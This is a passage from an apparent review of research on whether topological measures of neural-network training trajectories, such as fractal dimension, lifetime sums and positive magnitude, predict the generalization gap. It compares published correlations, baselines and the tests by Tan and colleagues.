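| GraphSAGE, MNIST | −0.28 / 0.67 | −0.26 / 0.74 | −0.27 / 0.70 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.15 / 0.48 | 0.07 / 0.97 | 0.11 / 0.72 |

E_1 has a higher mean than the dimension in every row. For the transformers, the dimension tracks the gap across learning rates as well as E_1 does, so E_1's advantage comes entirely from batch size. For the graph networks, the dimension fails to track the gap across either hyperparameter. Positive magnitude at the scale s = √n does about as well as E_1 overall, with a mean of 0.79 for ViT on CIFAR-10, 0.53 for GraphSAGE and 0.85 for GatedGCN. Ordinary magnitude at the same scale has a higher mean on GatedGCN, 0.91, although no theorem covers it.

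In five of the six transformer settings, the two batch-size coefficients are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. This would happen if, at every learning rate, E_1 and the dimension always moved in opposite directions as the batch size grew. A ranking by batch size alone would then have scored as well as E_1. Positive magnitude at s = √n has the same batch-size coefficients as E_1 for ViT on both data sets and for Swin on CIFAR-100, which fits this explanation. Andreeva and colleagues did not include the hyperparameters as baselines, so we can't tell from their results how much E_1 adds to them.

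E_1 has an advantage over batch size and learning rate, which can rank runs only if one knows in advance whether larger values go with a larger gap. E_1 had the right sign for both hyperparameters in all eight settings. For the learning rate, the direction changes between designs. The Euclidean lifetime sum normally grows with the learning rate, because longer steps make a longer path. Its learning-rate coefficient for ViT on CIFAR-10 was 0.95, so the gap probably grew with the learning rate too. In the MNIST grids that train from scratch, the gap shrinks as the learning rate grows. The dimension has a positive learning-rate coefficient in both designs, so it can't simply be a fixed function of the learning rate.

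Results with Euclidean distance were weaker for transformers. For ViT on CIFAR-10, the mean coefficient was 0.32 for E_1 and 0.18 for positive magnitude at s = √n, because both measures moved in the wrong direction with batch size. For Swin on CIFAR-100, the mean for E_1 is 0.74 in the main table but 0.46 in the appendix. The Euclidean E_1 did well for the graph networks, which needed no random projection, with means of 0.74 for GraphSAGE and 0.84 for GatedGCN. Andreeva and colleagues conclude that loss-based distances do better for graph networks too, but for E_1 this is true of the overall τ and not of Ψ.

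The theorem for lifetime sums covers the 0–1 loss but not cross-entropy, so the experiments that use the distance based on the 0–1 loss are closest to the theorem's setting. With this distance, E_1 had a mean of 0.81 for ViT on CIFAR-10, 0.58 for Swin on CIFAR-100, 0.66 for GraphSAGE and 0.82 for GatedGCN, close to the results for cross-entropy.

Two further experiments used ViT on CIFAR-10. Changing the optimizer made little difference to E_1 and positive magnitude, but the loss-based dimension did much better with SGD than with Adam. This may partly explain why the dimension looked better in 2023. The other experiment compared the new measures with gradient variance, a standard measure of how much the gradient varies between examples or batches. All three did about equally well. Andreeva and colleagues respond that they aimed to show that the shape of the trajectory matters, not to outperform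 existing measures. Even so, someone who only wants to predict the gap for this network could use gradient variance, without a tree or a table of distances.

Dupuis and colleagues tested the measures on diffusion models in 2025. Positive magnitude and E_1 both correlated very well with the gap between the models' training and test losses, but the results for E_1 were less clear on MNIST.

### Weight norm and hyperparameters as baselines

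In 2024, Tan and colleagues repeated the experiments of Dupuis and colleagues with the same networks, the same grid and the same code for the dimension. They added two baselines. One is the norm of the final weight vector. The other is the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is not a measure of the trained network at all, since the experimenter knows it before training starts. These are the Spearman correlations with the gap:

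| Network and data | Dimension, Euclidean | Dimension, loss-based | Weight norm | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, housing | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Seven layers, housing | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Five layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| Seven layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

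A baseline that correlates negatively with the gap is just as useful if the sign is known in advance. On the classification tasks, two hyperparameters set before training rank the runs better than the dimension computed from 5,000 recorded weight vectors. The weight norm, which takes one pass through the weights to compute, ranks them better than the dimension in all five rows.

However, networks with larger weights had larger gaps on housing data but smaller gaps on image data, so a user of the norm would have to find out which sign applies to a new task. The Euclidean dimension correlated positively with the gap in all five rows. The norm's lead also shrinks under the mean granulated coefficient. For the seven-layer network on MNIST, the coefficient was −0.83 for the norm, 0.88 for the Euclidean dimension and 0.90 for the loss-based dimension.

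Most of Tan and colleagues' values agree with those of Dupuis and colleagues, except for the loss-based dimension on AlexNet, where Dupuis and colleagues reported 0.93 in 2023 and Tan and colleagues reported −0.31 in 2024. In the 2024 experiments, several runs with high learning rates had a very high dimension despite a small gap. Tan and colleagues confirmed that these runs had all reached 100% training accuracy, but could not determine why they hadn't appeared in the earlier experiments. Noisy estimates may be a cause, since this dimension ranked the AlexNet runs very differently when it was computed from different stretches of the same runs. Both groups ran the AlexNet grid with one seed, so neither could see how much the result varies.

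### Correlations at a fixed learning rate

A baseline shows that the learning rate and batch size can explain the ranking, but not that they explain all of it. Tan and colleagues therefore computed partial correlations. To find the partial correlation between a measure and the gap given the learning rate, one fits the measure to the learning rate, fits the gap to the learning rate, and correlates the two sets of errors, or residuals, that the fits leave over. The following example has two runs at each of two learning rates:

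| Learning rate | Measure | Gap, points | Residual of measure | Residual of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.0 | 10 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Small | 3.2 | 9 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Large | 2.0 | 6 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Large | 2.2 | 5 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

The ordinary correlation between measure and gap is 0.90, because both are lower at the large learning rate. The partial correlation controlling for learning rate is −1, meaning that among runs with the same learning rate, the one with the larger measure always has the smaller gap.

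A permutation test checks whether a coefficient could be due to chance. It shuffles one of the two lists many times, which breaks any real relationship between them, and recomputes the coefficient after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a coefficient at least as far from zero as the original one.

Tan and colleagues tested each batch size separately, with six learning rates and ten seeds, which gives 60 runs per test. With that many runs, a coefficient has to be beyond about ±0.25 to be significant at the 5% level. This table counts the significant results among the six batch sizes, using Spearman's coefficient:

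| Network and data | Euclidean, positive | Euclidean, negative | Loss-based, positive | Loss-based, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, housing | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Seven layers, housing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Five layers, MNIST | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Seven layers, MNIST | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Two more Euclidean coefficients for the seven-layer network on MNIST, both 0.26, are borderline. In most settings, the learning rate can therefore account for the correlation between the Euclidean dimension and the gap.

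Tan and colleagues note that the learning rate explains the correlation less often for the loss-based dimension, and suggest that this may make it the better measure. The MNIST results support this. On housing data, however, 7 of the 8 significant correlations for the loss-based dimension are negative, as low as −0.82. At a given learning rate, runs with a larger dimension tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what the bounds would lead one to expect. Someone who used the dimension to choose between seeds on this data would tend to pick the run with the larger gap.

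In their second test, Tan and colleagues computed the conditional mutual information between the dimension and the gap, given the learning rate, again for each batch size. Jiang and colleagues introduced this score for pairs of networks. To estimate the score expected by chance, Tan and colleagues shuffled values only among runs with the same learning rate and batch size. This keeps the effect of the learning rate and removes any other link between the dimension and the gap. Partial correlation is less strict because it removes only the part of the learning rate's effect that the fitted line captures.

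On MNIST, the test found a significant dependence in only 4 of 24 cases (two networks, two distances and six batch sizes). On housing data, it found one in 20 of 24. But conditional mutual information does not measure the direction of a dependence, and the partial correlations on housing data were mostly negative. The dependence there is real, but it does not support using the dimension as a predictor that rises with the gap.

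The 20 non-significant results on MNIST do not prove independence, although Tan and colleagues treat them as if they did. Each learning rate had only ten runs, so the test could easily miss a weak link. The dimension estimates on MNIST are also noisy, which could hide much of a true relationship across seeds. The tests do show that, on MNIST, most of the correlation on the grid comes from differences between learning rates.

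### Starting from random labels

Another experiment changes the gap without changing the learning rate or the batch size. Tan and colleagues trained networks on the training images with random labels until they fitted those labels, then trained them from those weights on the correct labels. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas introduced this method in 2020 to show that SGD can reach solutions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tan and colleagues compared these networks with others that started from random weights, using a learning rate of 0.01, a batch size of 128 and at least 20 seeds per group.

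The networks that started from random labels had larger gaps, as intended, so a useful measure should be higher for them. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, both versions of the dimension were higher for these networks. With the five-layer network on MNIST and a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both versions were lower.

This result is the most damaging for the dimension, because no difference in hyperparameters can explain it. A run that drifts or jumps gets a low estimate anywhere in weight space, even near a bad solution, which makes the failure less surprising.

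### Changing the width

Tan and colleagues also trained the convolutional network on CIFAR-100 at a range of widths, with three seeds for each. As the width grew, test accuracy improved, got worse and then improved again, a pattern called double descent. But the generalization gap changed steadily in one direction up to a width multiplier of 16.

Neither version of the dimension tracked the generalization gap. The Euclidean dimension showed a double-descent pattern like that of test accuracy, and the loss-based dimension was unstable where test accuracy dipped. Tan and colleagues think the link between the Euclidean dimension and test accuracy is worth studying in its own right.

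This test is less clear-cut than the one with random labels because not every width reached 100% training accuracy, so all runs were stopped after 250,000 steps. The dimension had already failed for poorly fitted runs in the ResNet-18 experiment of Dupuis and colleagues, so the narrow networks may fall outside the measure's range. If so, the measure works only after training has fitted the data perfectly, and it cannot compare networks of different sizes when some are too small to do that.

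### Two conjectures about the cause

Tan and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch between the bounds and the experiments. The first is that the experiments may violate the theorems' assumptions. It is unclear which architectures and hyperparameters satisfy them, and earlier bounds also need conditions on the trajectory and the loss that may not hold in practice. The experiments certainly violate some assumptions. For example, the cross-entropy loss is unbounded and every run has finite length.

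The second is that the information term in the bounds may dominate. If it is large and varies between runs, a run with a lower dimension can have a larger gap without contradicting any theorem. Tan and colleagues suspect that some of their experiments are in this regime.

The experiment with random labels makes the second explanation plausible. Weights fitted to random labels on the training images probably contain a lot of information about those images, and the later trajectory starts from those weights. The information term could therefore be much larger for these networks than for networks that start from random weights. This would reconcile the result with the theorems, but it would also mean that the dimension alone cannot predict the gap whenever the dependence on the data varies. The stability-based bounds of Tuci and colleagues replace the information term with a stability parameter,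 but that parameter could differ just as much between the two kinds of start.

Tan and colleagues found no pattern that predicts when the dimension fails. They used only plain SGD, constant learning rates and the narrow hyperparameter grid of Dupuis and colleagues, so wider ranges might give different results. They suggest defining the dimension for a probability distribution over weights instead of a set of weights, or allowing it to vary along the trajectory.

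### Tests that lifetime sums have not faced

The main reply to this criticism is that lifetime sums and positive magnitude give stronger results. Andreeva and colleagues agree that the dimension performs poorly on transformers and graph networks, and present their measures as replacements. In April 2026, Tuci and colleagues described the correlation between lifetime sums and the gap as consistent across training runs, although it was weak for the smaller of the two MNIST networks they tested.

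Each trajectory study covers a handful of architectures and varies little besides the learning rate and the batch size. Tests on a wider range of networks could show where the measures work. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tested a non-topological measure on more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures, trained on four data sets. The measure estimates the gap from the curvature of the loss and the noise in the gradients. It correlated well with the gap for networks close to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights during training. Outside this regime, the correlation disappeared, so a study of only one regime would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

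None of the experiments described here, including those by Andreeva and colleagues, applied any of Tan and colleagues' tests to lifetime sums or positive magnitude. Partial correlations would need several seeds for each combination of hyperparameters, to compare runs with the same settings. Starting from random labels would be the hardest test. Under the 0–1 loss, the lifetime sum is 0 for any network that stays at 100% training accuracy throughout the recorded steps, so it could not distinguish such networks that started from random labels from those that did not. Under cross-entropy, the distances would be positive, and the result is hard to predict.
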